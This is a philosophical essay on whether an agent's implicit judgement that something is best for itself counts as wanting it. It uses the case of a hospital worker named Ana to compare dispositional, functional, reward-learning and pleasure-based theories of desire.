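# Whether an agent's implicit judgements of its own best interest amount to wanting

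## The question and the terms it needs

Wanting, or desire, is the state of mind people usually cite to explain why somebody did something. Philosophers disagree about what it is, including how it relates to judgements of one's own interest. If an agent implicitly judges that something would be best for itself, does it already want that thing, or is wanting a further state?

Suppose Ana has worked for six years in the accounts office of a small hospital. Her experience of the work, the hours and her own health has led her to implicitly judge that leaving would be best for her, but she has never had the thought "I would be better off leaving." Does Ana want to leave?

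A friend who knows Ana well might say that of course she wants to leave and just hasn't admitted it yet. Ana might reply that she has never wanted to leave at all, and she would not obviously be wrong. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "her mind treats leaving as best for her" can describe quite different facts.

### What "implicit" can mean

Ana may have a belief that she has never put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that there are eight planets, and so also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. It is implausible that the mind stores a separate sentence for each of these beliefs. A common solution, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a person implicitly believes whatever she could swiftly derive from her explicit beliefs. Ana believes that the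 work is making her ill, that another hospital would take her on at the same pay, and that nothing about her present post makes up for the headaches. She has not put these together, but would do so in a second if asked. Swiftness comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between what Ana implicitly believes and what she could merely work out.

Her denial would not settle the matter either. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) describes people who sincerely endorse a proposition whenever they think about it, but whose decisions and automatic reactions conflict with it.

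On a value-estimate reading, Ana needs no belief on the subject. Psychologists call a memory implicit when past exposure changes how a person performs without her consciously recalling it. For example, someone who has forgotten a list of word pairs may still find it easier to learn the second time. Ana's job could have affected her in a similar way. Reinforcement learning is a framework in which an agent adjusts its choices according to the reward that follows them. On this model, Ana's brain keeps a running estimate of the reward each option tends to bring, and every bad week lowers the estimate for staying until the estimate for leaving is higher. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield credit the framework with helping researchers to understand brains and build artificial agents, but they consider it an open question how biological systems acquire their reward function.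 This matters because an estimate of reward is an estimate of Ana's good only if what serves as reward in her brain tracks what is good for her, and the calculation does not guarantee that it does.

The words may instead describe a pattern that an observer finds in Ana's behaviour. She turns down training that would pay off in three years, keeps her savings within reach and never gets round to hanging a picture in her office. A chess program can show a similar kind of pattern. Its many specific strategies lead it to bring its queen out early in nearly every game, though no line of its code contains that instruction. Certain marine bacteria carry internal magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down towards the sediment and away from oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to them. An observer who said that the bacteria treat deep water as best for them would be describing how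 they are built. Talk of wants can claim equally little. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an online essay, uses "wants" to mean only that an AI steers back towards a target whatever gets in the way.

If an observer attributes implicit judgements to an agent on the basis of its behaviour, there is little difference between judging and wanting, perhaps too little, because the same behaviour is the evidence for both. If the judgements are beliefs, they are more distinct from wants. If they are value estimates, it is unclear whether they are judgements at all.

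### Enough for wanting, required for wanting, or the same as wanting

Ana's case raises the question of sufficiency, which is whether having the judgement is enough for having the want. The necessity claim is the converse, that nobody wants a thing unless her mind has judged it best for her. The identity claim is that the judgement and the want are the same state. Identity implies both sufficiency and necessity. Neither of those implies the other, and together they do not imply identity.

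Suppose a man judges that physiotherapy would be best for his back, but he feels no pull towards it and makes no plan to do it. If that is possible, judging something best is not sufficient for wanting it, even if he wants only what he judges best for him. Dennis Stampe, whose theory of desire appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), thought that a person can consistently claim to believe something good while not wanting it.

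The claim that wanting something requires implicitly judging it to be in one's own best interest faces problems sooner. A woman watching the news wants rescuers to reach a stranger trapped in a flooded house. She will never meet him, and she hasn't judged, even implicitly, that his rescue is best for her. People can even want things that are against their own interest, as in two cases from Heathwood (2019), *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*. In one, you divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto yourself, because each of them matters as much as you do. In the other, milder case, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You pretend to be full and let your friend have it, and although your craving lasts all evening, you go on preferring that outcome. Heathwood holds that in both cases you did what you most wanted but not what was best for you.

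A defender of the necessity claim can answer that the giver must, at some level, have judged generosity best for herself. Nothing in the pizza case supports this answer apart from the necessity claim itself. The answer also comes close to psychological hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake, and it is hard to reconcile with parents wanting their children to do well and fans wanting their team to win.

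The identity claim could fail even if the other two held. If every best-interest judgement a creature made promptly caused a want, and its wants had no other source, judgement and want would always occur together. They would still be two states, because a cause is distinct from its effect. Some philosophers raise the same objection to equating desire with pleasure, arguing that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, desire cannot be pleasure.

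The example of the stranger in the flooded house therefore refutes the unrestricted claims of necessity and identity, but it does not affect Ana's case. If there are several kinds of wanting, a settled judgement of one's own interest may be one of them.

### Best for me, good, and what I have reason to do

Philosophers have written far less about judgements of the form "this is best for me" than about judgements that something is good, or that there is reason to do it. The three can differ. Leaving her job may be best for Ana but bad on the whole, because nobody else can run the hospital's payroll. If she has promised her manager to stay until the audit, she also has a reason to stay, whatever the effect on her or on the payroll.

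Socrates may have held that to want something is to think it good, which is a view about goodness in general. T. M. Scanlon's version is about reasons, since he takes a motivating desire to be a judgement about what one has reason to do. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to a collection on the nature of desire, discuss the old thesis that seeing some good in a thing is necessary for desiring it, which philosophers call the guise of the good. The woman watching the flood surely sees some good in the stranger's rescue, so she is a counterexample to this thesis only if "good" is replaced with "best for me".

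The difference also affects whether the argument that believing something good is a way of wanting it applies to Ana's judgement. It does if any favourable judgement is enough. It may not if the argument requires a judgement that the thing is good all things considered, because she may have concluded only that leaving is best for her.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The standard explanation of action uses two mental states, belief and desire. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one in it. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, traces this picture to David Hume. In this picture, beliefs represent how things are and how the agent could change them, and desires move her towards how they might be. Hume's followers keep the two strictly separate. On the view that Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction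 of Fit*, describes as pretty standard, whatever a person believes, she will not act without a separate desire.

If Ana's judgement is a belief, a Humean will look for something else to turn it into a wish to leave, such as a standing desire for her own good. Most people presumably have such a desire, which would explain why judging something best for oneself and wanting it regularly occur together even though they are different states.

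Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell Elizabeth Anscombe's best-known illustration of the contrast between belief and desire. A man shops with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record because they ought to fit the world, while desires are like the list because the world is meant to fit them. Michael Smith restated this difference in "direction of fit" as a difference in how the two states function. When it appears to a person that *p* is false, her belief that *p* tends to disappear, whereas her desire that *p* tends to persist and to dispose her to make *p* true.

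Sobel and Copp doubt that this explains the difference. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry, because she takes the appearance for an illusion. One could require that she accept the appearance as accurate, but to accept it is to believe it, so the account would explain belief in terms of belief. The account also has trouble with desires. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win until it starts losing, so she loses the desire just when Smith's test requires it to last. The fan may be an exception that the word "tends" allows for. The circularity is harder to answer, and it counts against direction of fit as a definition, though less against its use as a rough guide.

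By that guide, Ana's judgement looks like a belief. If the other hospital turned out to be worse, her judgement that leaving is best for her would be mistaken and she ought to give it up, whereas a desire to leave is not mistaken merely because she hasn't left. But the test compares a belief and a desire with the same content, and here the judgement is that leaving would be best for Ana, while the desire is that she leave. A single state might be correct or mistaken about what is best for her and also move her towards leaving. Philosophers call such hybrids "besires" and dispute whether there are any.

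The word "desire" can also mislead. Philosophers often use it as a technical term for any state that motivates, as PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes. On that usage, the question about Ana is only whether her judgement motivates her at all. Heathwood distinguishes a behavioural want, a disposition to try to get something for whatever reason, from attraction, which is finding the thing genuinely appealing. Ana could have the behavioural want without the attraction.

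### What makes a definition functional

Functionalism is the theory that what makes a mental state the kind of state it is is the job it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) introduces it by comparison with a mousetrap, which can be made of any material as long as it traps or kills mice. A simple functional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes pain, roughly, as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. By this definition, any creature with a state that does all this is in pain, whether it has neurons or silicon.

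The behaviourists, an earlier school, tried to define mental states by outward behaviour alone. For them, "Blanca wants some coffee" might have meant that she is disposed to order coffee when someone offers it. But she may want coffee and still refuse it because she wants sleep more. A functionalist can add the condition "if she has no stronger desire to avoid coffee", but a behaviourist could not, because it mentions another mental state.

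The definition now looks circular, because it uses desire to define desire. In 1972 David Lewis avoided this problem by building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. His method is to write down everything the theory claims about how mental states interact, replace each mental word with a variable, and assert that there are states *x*, *y* and *z* that stand in those relations to one another, to stimulation and to behaviour. The whole pattern of relations defines all the mental words at once. A creature has a desire if it has a set of states that fits the pattern and is in the state that occupies desire's place.

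This procedure does not require a person to have noticed or stated anything. By a given definition, Ana wants to leave if and only if her judgement does the job that the definition assigns to wanting, whatever she would say about it and however firm the judgement is. The answer therefore depends on which job the theorist chooses. Theorists have proposed producing action, giving pleasure, directing attention and driving learning.

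### What depends on the answer

Suppose Ana lets the deadline for renewing her contract pass. If she wanted to leave, the lapse starts to look like something she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire describes a similar case, in which a desire for a new inkstand makes someone clumsy enough to destroy the old one but has no effect on the person's thoughts or feelings. Theories of praise also depend on whether judging something good amounts to desiring it. In the tradition of Kant, a person earns moral credit for acting from her grasp of her duty but not for acting from a desire. Nomy Arpaly holds that credit requires acting on a desire for what is in fact good. If judging something good amounted to desiring it, the two positions would be hard to distinguish.

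The question bears more directly on well-being. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* sets out a theory on which what is good in itself for people is getting what they want. If judging something best for oneself is enough for wanting it, then Ana's judgement helps to make itself true, because leaving would do her some good simply because she had implicitly judged that it would. Heathwood's own version of the theory avoids this by counting only attraction as the relevant kind of wanting. He describes a smoker who resists constant cravings for a month because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. Throughout the month the man gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke, but he is miserable.

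A definition of wanting also determines which creatures count as having wants. Rats appear to want to get away from cats but seem to lack any concept of the good, so a definition that required a judgement about what is good would exclude them. A definition that accepted an observer's description would include the magnetic bacteria. Fred Dretske, who denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, regarded the exact boundary of belief as largely a matter of terminology. It is harder to regard the boundary of wanting that way if the desire-fulfilment theory is right, because that boundary would then also decide which creatures can be better or worse off.

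## Functional definitions of wanting and what each says of a best-interest judgement

Most philosophers who define wanting define it by what it leads people to do. They tend to begin from Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get."

### Readiness to act

A person can want something without trying to get it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and isn't willing to go shopping. She would get one if it were less trouble, which suggests that to desire *p*, where *p* is any state of affairs, is to be disposed to act in a way that brings *p* about. But a woman who stutters is disposed to act in a way that brings about stuttering, and she may have no desire to stutter. The usual fix is to define desiring *p* as being disposed to do whatever one believes will probably bring *p* about.

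Michael Smith developed this dispositional definition in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that explaining an action by the agent's reason means citing a goal she had, so a theory of motivation needs an account of what having a goal is. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe his answer as a functional role consisting only of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. Anscombe also required that a person see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", as quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable*.

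By Smith's definition, turning down the training and never hanging the picture are poor evidence that Ana wants to leave the hospital, because she doesn't believe that either will get her out. A better test would be how she would respond to an advertisement for the same job, at the same pay, somewhere else. If she would apply, other things being equal, she wants to leave, even though she has never thought that she would be better off gone. If she would find nothing wrong with the advertisement and still not apply, with nothing holding her back, she doesn't want to leave, whatever she has implicitly judged about her interests.

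Much depends on the phrase "other things being equal". In Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker state the condition that someone who desires *p* would, other things being equal, perform an act if she took it to be conducive to *p*. They also report the standard complaint that the condition seems to amount to "she would do it unless she didn't" if the other things are left unspecified, and that a full list of them would never end.

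Implicit states make this worse. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis credits C. B. Martin with refuting the simple idea that having a disposition just means that one would respond if prompted. Some dispositions vanish at the moment when something would trigger them. Ana's disposition to leave could be one of these. The advertisement might frighten her into thinking about her pension, and by the time she had finished thinking she would no longer be ready to go. If wanting is just what she would do when prompted, then on the day before she saw the advertisement she did not want to leave. Someone who thinks of a disposition as a real condition of the mind, which the prompt happened to destroy, can say that she did.

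Maria Alvarez, another contributor to the collection, thinks that desires, unlike ordinary dispositions, must be manifested. A sugar cube is soluble even if it never gets wet, but nobody would say that someone wants holidays if they never think about them, look forward to one or consider taking one. Alvarez counts feelings and remarks, as well as actions, as manifestations, so it would be enough if Ana's mood lifted whenever a colleague resigned. On this view, a judgement that has so far not been manifested in any way isn't a want.

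Even if Ana passes the test, her judgement may not be the want itself. A glass is fragile because of how its molecules hold together, and one can distinguish the fragility from the structure that explains it. Similarly, Ana's judgement may make her ready to leave without being the readiness. Smith's definition could then support the claim that her judgement is sufficient for wanting, but not that the two are identical.

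The definition also seems to leave out desires that no action could satisfy. A person may want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Defenders usually reply that these are wishes, which resemble desires but aren't desires. Young children don't seem to make this distinction. In "Wanting* and Its Symptoms", Neil Roughley cites the developmental psychologists Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman, who found that children use the word "want" even for things they think they can't get. Ana can leave, so the problem doesn't affect her present judgement. It would if she had implicitly judged that the best thing for her was never to have taken the job.

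### What the state is for

Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample to Smith's kind of definition. A tennis player believes that if he serves a certain way, he will double-fault. The belief makes him nervous, and his nerves make him serve that way. He is now disposed to do what he believes will bring about a double fault, but he certainly doesn't want one. A defender might answer that a player who really wanted a double fault would also be ready to get it in other ways, such as by stepping over the line. But we can easily imagine a player so nervous that his nerves make him commit every error he thinks of.

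Ruth Millikan (1984) and David Papineau (1987) define desire by its biological function instead of by a disposition to act. On the simplest version, a desire for *p* is a state whose function is to produce actions that bring *p* about. On a slightly different version, the function belongs to the systems that produce action, and they perform it by satisfying desires. "Function" is used in the biologist's sense, in which a heart has the function of pumping blood even while it is failing. Likewise, a state can be a desire even if it doesn't dispose anyone to do anything. The tennis player's belief produces double faults, but that is not its function, so on this account it is not a desire to double-fault.

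Ana's judgement about leaving her accounts job is too specific for natural selection to have given it a purpose of its own, so any purpose it has must come from the machinery that produced it. If the judgement is a belief, produced by machinery that exists to register how things are, then it isn't a want, even if it reliably gets her to apply for other jobs. If it is a running estimate of reward, it belongs to machinery that exists to steer her choices, and the case for calling it a want is much better. It would still be a want if she became too depressed to act on it. If "implicit" refers only to a pattern in her behaviour, there may be no inner state to have a purpose.

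The drawback is that the relevant fact is hard to observe. Ana's friend can see what she does with an advertisement, but not what natural selection favoured a mental mechanism for. The same mechanism may also both register facts and steer conduct. Creatures that kept track of what was good for them may have left more descendants because keeping track led them to act.

### What counts as reward

Fred Dretske (1988) held that an agent's desires determine which outcomes drive its reward-based learning. Timothy Schroeder (2004) turned this into a complete definition, on which to desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive that kind of learning. This means that *p* is a reward for the agent, and the sense that *p* has come about strengthens whatever led up to it.

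Schroeder treats desire as a natural kind, something whose nature scientists discover, as chemists discovered the nature of water. He thinks the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of most of what people associate with desire, including action, pleasure and some shifts of attention. On his reading of the evidence, the system itself drives learning, so he concludes that desire consists in driving learning and that its familiar signs are effects. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* (2025) similarly holds that understanding mental states requires "rich engagement with the science."

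The simplest formula for reward-based learning shows what the definition implies for Ana:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (reward received − old estimate)

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast she learns. Suppose her estimate for staying is 5, a week of headaches is worth 1, and *a* is 0.25. The difference is −4, and a quarter of that is −1, so her estimate falls to 4.

Under Schroeder's definition, her desires are whatever makes a week of headaches worth 1 to her rather than 5, so they help set the "reward received" term in the formula. If her judgement is a value estimate, it is the learned quantity on the left of the formula. She therefore wants to sleep and to be free of headaches, but that does not make her judgement that leaving is best for her a want. Under the purpose-based definition, the same judgement does count as a want.

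In many versions of the model, however, reaching a situation with a high estimate works as a reward for the step that led there, so a high estimate for leaving would itself produce some learning. Schroeder could reply that this gives Ana at most an instrumental desire to leave, meaning that she wants to leave only for what it leads to. An intrinsic desire would mean wanting to leave at least partly for its own sake. If the prospect of leaving still worked as a reward after the headaches had stopped, that would be evidence that she had come to want it for itself.

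The definition has the advantage that a desire can stay equally strong while its effects vary. A parent may do less for a child when tired or in low spirits, but it would be odd to infer that the parent wants the child's welfare less then. If Ana would apply for the other job on a Saturday morning but not on a Tuesday night, Schroeder needn't say that she wants to leave only at weekends. The corresponding drawback is that a creature unable to move or feel could still desire sunny days, provided that it could represent and learn in the right way. Most people will find this wrong, because no one learns what a desire is by learning about reinforcement. Schroeder has to hold that ordinary ideas about desire count for little in deciding what desire is.

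### Enough of the whole role

Other theorists define desire by several effects together. A person who wants tea will typically make some, find the thought of it pleasant, regard it as a good idea and notice reasons for having it. These theorists can also include commonplaces about desire, such as that creatures tend to want what they need to survive. Following Lewis's 1972 method of defining all the mental words together, they can then define a desire as the internal state that plays enough of the role these truths describe, though this leaves "enough" unspecified. On this definition, someone can want something without getting pleasure from the thought of it, or without ever acting on the desire.

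Ana thinks that leaving would be good, which is one item on the list. But for Lewis, the want is whichever internal state causes the relevant effects. If her judgement itself makes her notice advertisements, lifts her mood when she pictures her last day and would make her send her application, then the judgement is the want. If the judgement instead causes a second state that does all this, the second state is the want, though the two cases would look the same to an observer.

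Donald Davidson holds that desires are states of the whole person, so there is no internal state to pick out as the want. A person has the desires that the best interpretation of her behaviour would ascribe to her. The interpreter must follow general principles, such as making her means fit her ends as far as possible. This gives some support to the third reading of "implicit", on which Ana's judgement is a pattern that an observer finds. The refused training, the accessible savings and even the bare wall, which showed little about her readiness to take steps towards leaving, all become evidence, because a wish to leave makes sense of them together. Her sincere denial is evidence too. If the best interpretation includes a want, it ascribes both the judgement and the want to Ana, and there may be no further fact about whether one is the other.

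### The contrast with pleasure

Galen Strawson defines desire without reference to action. He holds that to desire *p* is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that *p* and displeasure in its seeming that not-*p*. One reason is that he thinks no state can be about anything without consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states closest to desire. He also thinks it conceivable that some creatures could have feelings about how things go but be unable to act. His Weather Watchers are such creatures, and it is natural to say that they want the weather that would please them.

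Döring and Eker think that a dispositional theorist can accommodate the Weather Watchers, because an agent may have an inclination to act that nothing could ever trigger. They give the example of John, who longs to see the Belle Époque at first hand and has no interest in the early Middle Ages. He can't travel to either period, but it still seems right that he is inclined to go to the Belle Époque and not to the early Middle Ages.

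Carolyn Morillo argued differently for a pleasure-based definition. She held that desires explain actions in a non-trivial way, so a desire can't simply be a disposition to act. Drawing on neuroscience, she identified episodes of pleasure with the reward system's release of dopamine. She concluded that these episodes are desires because action originates in them, together with belief. Schroeder accepts that the reward system has this central role but thinks its activity causes pleasure rather than being pleasure.

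Judging a thing best for oneself doesn't guarantee pleasure at the prospect. By Strawson's definition, Ana could want to leave without knowing it, and we could find out by letting her believe for a minute that she had already left. By Morillo's definition, a want is an episode of pleasure, so a settled judgement that lasts for months can't be one.

Pleasure may be the wrong feeling to look for. Döring and Eker point out that someone can strongly desire to attend a close relative's funeral without being disposed to enjoy it. They find it more plausible that a person who wants something is disposed to feel some relief when it seems to have happened. Relief also suits Ana's case better, since she may not imagine her next job as especially good and may only be tired of this one.

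The definitions give these verdicts on her:

| Definition of wanting | Is Ana's judgement a want? | Reading of "implicit" that most favours a yes | Fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositional (Smith) | Yes, if it consists in a readiness to do what she believes will get her out; if it only causes the readiness, she has the want but the judgement isn't it | Belief or value estimate | She would pass over an easy way out with nothing holding her back |
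| Purpose-based (Millikan, Papineau) | Yes for a value estimate; no for a belief that exists only to register facts | Value estimate | The mechanism behind the belief also exists to produce action |
| Learning-based (Schroeder) | No, or at most a want for leaving as a means | None; a value estimate comes nearest | The prospect of leaving works as a reward in its own right |
| Whole role (Lewis) | Yes, if the judgement itself does most of the causal work | Belief or value estimate | A second state, which the judgement sets off, does the work |
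| Best interpretation (Davidson) | Ana may well have the want, but it need not be the judgement | Observed pattern | Her denials and other conduct make better sense without the want |
| Pleasure-based (Strawson) | Not by itself | Belief, if it comes with a disposition to feel | Seeming to have left would leave her cold, or please her |
| Pleasure-based (Morillo) | No | None | None, so long as the judgement is a lasting state |

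### When the judgement does the moving

The definitions that rely on action face an objection that is central to Ana's case. Suppose a father judges that it would be good to attend a parent-teacher association meeting, and he goes, though he wasn't looking forward to it and would have been glad if it had been cancelled. If asked why he went, he would say that it seemed a good thing to do. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon think that a judgement like this can lead to action without any prior desire. Smith (1989) describes McDowell and Mark Platts as holding that cognitive states alone can constitute a motivating reason, the psychological state that explains why someone acted.

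If they are right, the father's judgement qualifies as a desire to go to the meeting under Smith's definition, because he is disposed to do whatever he believes will get him there. McDowell and Scanlon regard judging something good and desiring it as very different states, and they conclude that defining desire by its effects on action misses the difference.

Millikan and Papineau can deal with the tennis player because producing double faults is no part of the purpose of a belief about double faults. But they do not do much better with beliefs about what is good, since the purpose of those beliefs may well include producing action. This is even more likely for beliefs about what is good for oneself, because a creature that formed such beliefs and ignored them would get little benefit from them.

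The objection depends on two claims, that the judgement can move a person on its own and that it is not a desire. Humeans deny the first claim, and Wiest, in the journal *Aporia*, sets out Smith's argument for denying it. Smith argues that having a motivating reason means having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state with the direction of fit of a desire, not a belief. He infers that beliefs "are not the right kind of state to embody the having of goals".

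In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit replies to Smith and denies that his arguments settle the matter in the Humeans' favour. One gap is that if direction of fit is a matter of how a state functions, McDowell can say that the father's judgement is a besire, which functions as both a belief and a desire. Replying that no belief can move anyone by itself would just repeat the Humeans' conclusion.

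A general theory of belief might give the Humean some independent support. According to *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (1998), to believe something is to be disposed to behave in ways that would best satisfy one's desires if it were true. Without the desires, the belief no longer favours any particular conduct. This is plausible for many beliefs about Ana's interests. Her manager may share her belief that leaving would be best for her, but he may hide the advertisements because he wants to keep her. What each of them does about the belief depends on what each wants.

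Neil Sinhababu, another defender of Hume, adds that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises. Ana could easily meet this condition if she has the standing desire for her own good that most people have. Once her mind works out that leaving is a means to that good or an instance of it, a desire to leave should follow automatically and without her noticing, at least to the extent that she is rational. The desire would not follow if she had stopped caring what happened to her, or if she cared but failed to connect the judgement with her own good.

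The Humean has to find a desire behind every action, even when the agent can't find one. *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* objects that this makes the theory true by stipulation. If acting proves that one desired the end, then looking carefully at one's motives and finding no desire is no evidence that the desire was absent. Hume's answer was that some desires are calm. A student who drags herself away from a party to revise feels only the pull of the party, but on his view a calm desire gets her to her books.

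The only evidence for the calm desire may be the revising itself. The lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare raise much the same worry, that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then of course there will be a desire whenever anyone acts. The worry is weaker in Ana's case than in the student's or the father's, because there is plenty of independent evidence that people care about their own good. For example, they step back from the kerb, and bad news about their health upsets them. So the Humean would not be inventing a desire for her own good just to explain one resignation.

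Other accounts would accept that the father's judgement moves him and distinguish it from a desire by what he feels. *What desire is* (Sinhababu, 2005) defines desire by two conditions. First, someone who desires a thing and has it consciously in mind that some action can bring it about will do that action. Second, her beliefs about the thing must be linked to her feelings, for instance by her being pleased when it starts to seem more likely or displeased when it starts to seem less likely. The father meets the first condition but appears to fail the second, since he would have been glad of a cancellation. On this definition, then, his judgement can move him without being a desire.

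Feeling separates desire from duty fairly well, but it is less good at separating desire from a judgement of one's own interest, because most people are pleased to learn that what they think best for them has become likely. If Ana's spirits rise when she hears that the other hospital is hiring, her judgement may be a desire, or she may have wanted her own good all along and judge that leaving would serve it. If she feels nothing, then by Sinhababu's definition she doesn't want to leave, even though her judgement may well get her to apply.

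One can also accept the result and say that a judgement that moves someone is a desire. Smith did something close to this when he considered hopes and wishes, which share desire's direction of fit. He restated the Humean theory using Davidson's broad term "pro-attitude" in place of "desire". Döring and Eker report that Eric Schwitzgebel treats the difference between desiring something and believing it good as only a nuance. They think the difference is considerably bigger, although they agree that the dispositions involved in desiring something and in believing it good can overlap.

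The result applies only to judgements of goodness that move people to act, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to desire-as-belief, the thesis that every judgement of goodness is a desire. If Ana's judgement would make her answer the advertisement, it is a behavioural want in Heathwood's sense. She may still not find leaving attractive, which is probably what she means when she says she has never wanted to go.

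Roughley argues that wants need not motivate anyone, and he treats the urges, pleasures and shifts of attention that go with them as symptoms. He thinks that defining wanting by these effects distorts its first-person and practical character. Similarly, a doctor who defined measles as whatever produces the rash could not say whether a patient without a rash had it. Roughley's position fits Ana's denial better than any of the functional definitions do, because under it her friend cannot overrule her just by predicting what she would do. But it also requires an account of what the first-person character of a want could be when the person has never voiced or noticed it, which is the kind of want her friend thinks she has.

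## Imagined cases and surveys in which wanting and judging best come apart

Philosophers test definitions of wanting by imagining people who judge something best for themselves but don't seem to want it, or who want something they don't judge best. If people can really be like this, Ana's friend needs a further argument to get from "she has judged that leaving is best for her" to "she wants to leave".

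### Knowing what is best and wanting no part of it

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, takes from Thomas Schwartz the case of a patient who knows that a dental procedure involving drilling is in his long-term interest but does not want it at all. The patient's judgement is fully conscious, so he can't lack the desire merely because he hasn't noticed the judgement.

"Wants no part of it" may be an exaggeration, though. Perhaps he does want to go but wants even more to avoid the drill. Suppose the dentist offered a painless version. If he would accept at once, he may have wanted to go all along for the sake of healthy teeth, with his fear being stronger. But wanting the painless version may not mean wanting the painful one, just as someone who would accept a free sports car may not want to buy one at full price. The patient judged the treatment best for him with the drilling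 included, and he doesn't seem to want that.

Heathwood, who uses the case to discuss well-being, thinks that missing the appointment is good for the patient in itself and bad for him only because it leads to toothache and meals he can't eat. If the patient were going to die straight after the appointment whatever he did, he would be better off missing it. So his judgement is about his whole future, while his reluctance is about the next hour. Hume observed that the same good causes a violent passion when it is near and only a calm one when it is remote. A Humean can therefore say that the patient has a calm desire for the treatment, but again needs evidence for that desire apart from the judgement itself.

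The patient's fear could be hiding his want, but Michael Stocker's *Desiring the Bad* (1979) describes people who have no such fear. Part of the paper appears in the University of Notre Dame lecture notes *Weakness of the will and the appearance of the good* (2008). Stocker argues against the thesis that whatever a person believes to be good must attract her. One of his examples is depression, in which a person can see an available good and feel no desire for it. Another is a politician who believes that it would be good to help certain people but has stopped caring about them because he is bitter about how he was treated.

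An opponent might say that the politician is attracted to a different good, his own peace of mind. Stocker replies that the politician would then have to think his peace of mind better than all the good he could do for others, which is implausibly selfish. Bitterness explains his indifference well enough without that assumption. But the politician's judgement is about what is good for other people, so someone could accept everything Stocker says about him and still hold that people are always attracted to what they judge good for themselves. Depression matters more here because a depressed person can also be indifferent to her own good.

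One reply is that she doesn't really make the judgement. When she says that a walk would do her good, she may be repeating what her doctor told her, or remembering what walks used to do for her, while expecting nothing from this one. That is probably true of some depressed people, but we would need a reason other than a wish to save the theory to think it true of all of them. *Motivations to Experience Happiness or Sadness in Depression* followed people with major depression outside the laboratory and found that they were consistently less motivated to experience happiness than people without it. This fits both Stocker's description and the reply, because we can't tell from it whether the participants still judged that happiness would be good for them.

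Another reply is that the depressed person still wants the walk, but her illness stops the want from having its usual effects. This is possible on the purpose-based definitions. If she says she doesn't want anything, that is some evidence that the illness has removed the want, but it isn't conclusive, since Ana says much the same and her friend doesn't believe her.

The weakest version of the sufficiency claim is that judging something best *normally* brings wanting with it. Sarah Stroud's argument, which the University of Notre Dame notes summarise, gives this version some support. If judgement and intention were only accidentally connected, there could be a world of people who act intentionally but never do what they judge they have most reason to do. If that world is impossible, the connection is not accidental, though the two might still not be identical.

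Unlike Ana, the patient and the depressed person have both thought about what would be good for them. A case that Heathwood takes from Fred Feldman is closer to Ana's. Lois is taking some children round a museum when she overhears visitors saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs. She agrees, and she wants not to be eaten by one. Heathwood compares this with a day on which she doesn't hear the remark and so, he says, never has any desires about being eaten by a dinosaur.

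On the quieter day, Lois surely still believed that being eaten would be bad for her, in the way people believe that there are fewer than ten planets. If Heathwood describes her correctly, she had the implicit judgement without the want. One could object that she would have run if a skeleton had come to life, but that may show only that she was ready to *start* wanting to get away. Implicit judgements are most likely to be wants when they are already having some effect. Ana's friend can reply that Lois's belief made no difference to her day, whereas Ana's judgement is already affecting what she does with her savings.

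### Wanting what one has not judged best

The person who turns the trolley on himself does what he most wants, though he knows it is worse for him. A defender of the necessity claim could make a narrower claim instead, that people find *appealing* only what they judge best for themselves. This fits the trolley case, because the man acts even though dying does not appeal to him. But the narrower claim fails in other cases because, as Heathwood points out, we are sympathetic beings, and the prospect of another person getting what she wants often appeals to us too.

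He adds that if you would have loved to see your friend eat the last slice of pizza, and would have felt guilty eating it yourself, giving it away may well have been best for you. In that case, giving it away is best partly because of what you want, so your wanting can't depend, as the necessity claim requires, on first judging that giving it away is best.

Selfless people are only some of those who don't do what they judge best for themselves. Weakness of will, in the sense philosophers usually discuss, is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. A man who thinks he should keep to his diet eats a doughnut. Socrates appears to argue in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody ever does this. The University of Notre Dame notes set out two principles that together lead to the same conclusion:

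1. Anyone who judges that A is better than B, all things considered, is more strongly motivated to do A.
2. Anyone who acts intentionally does what she is most strongly motivated to do.

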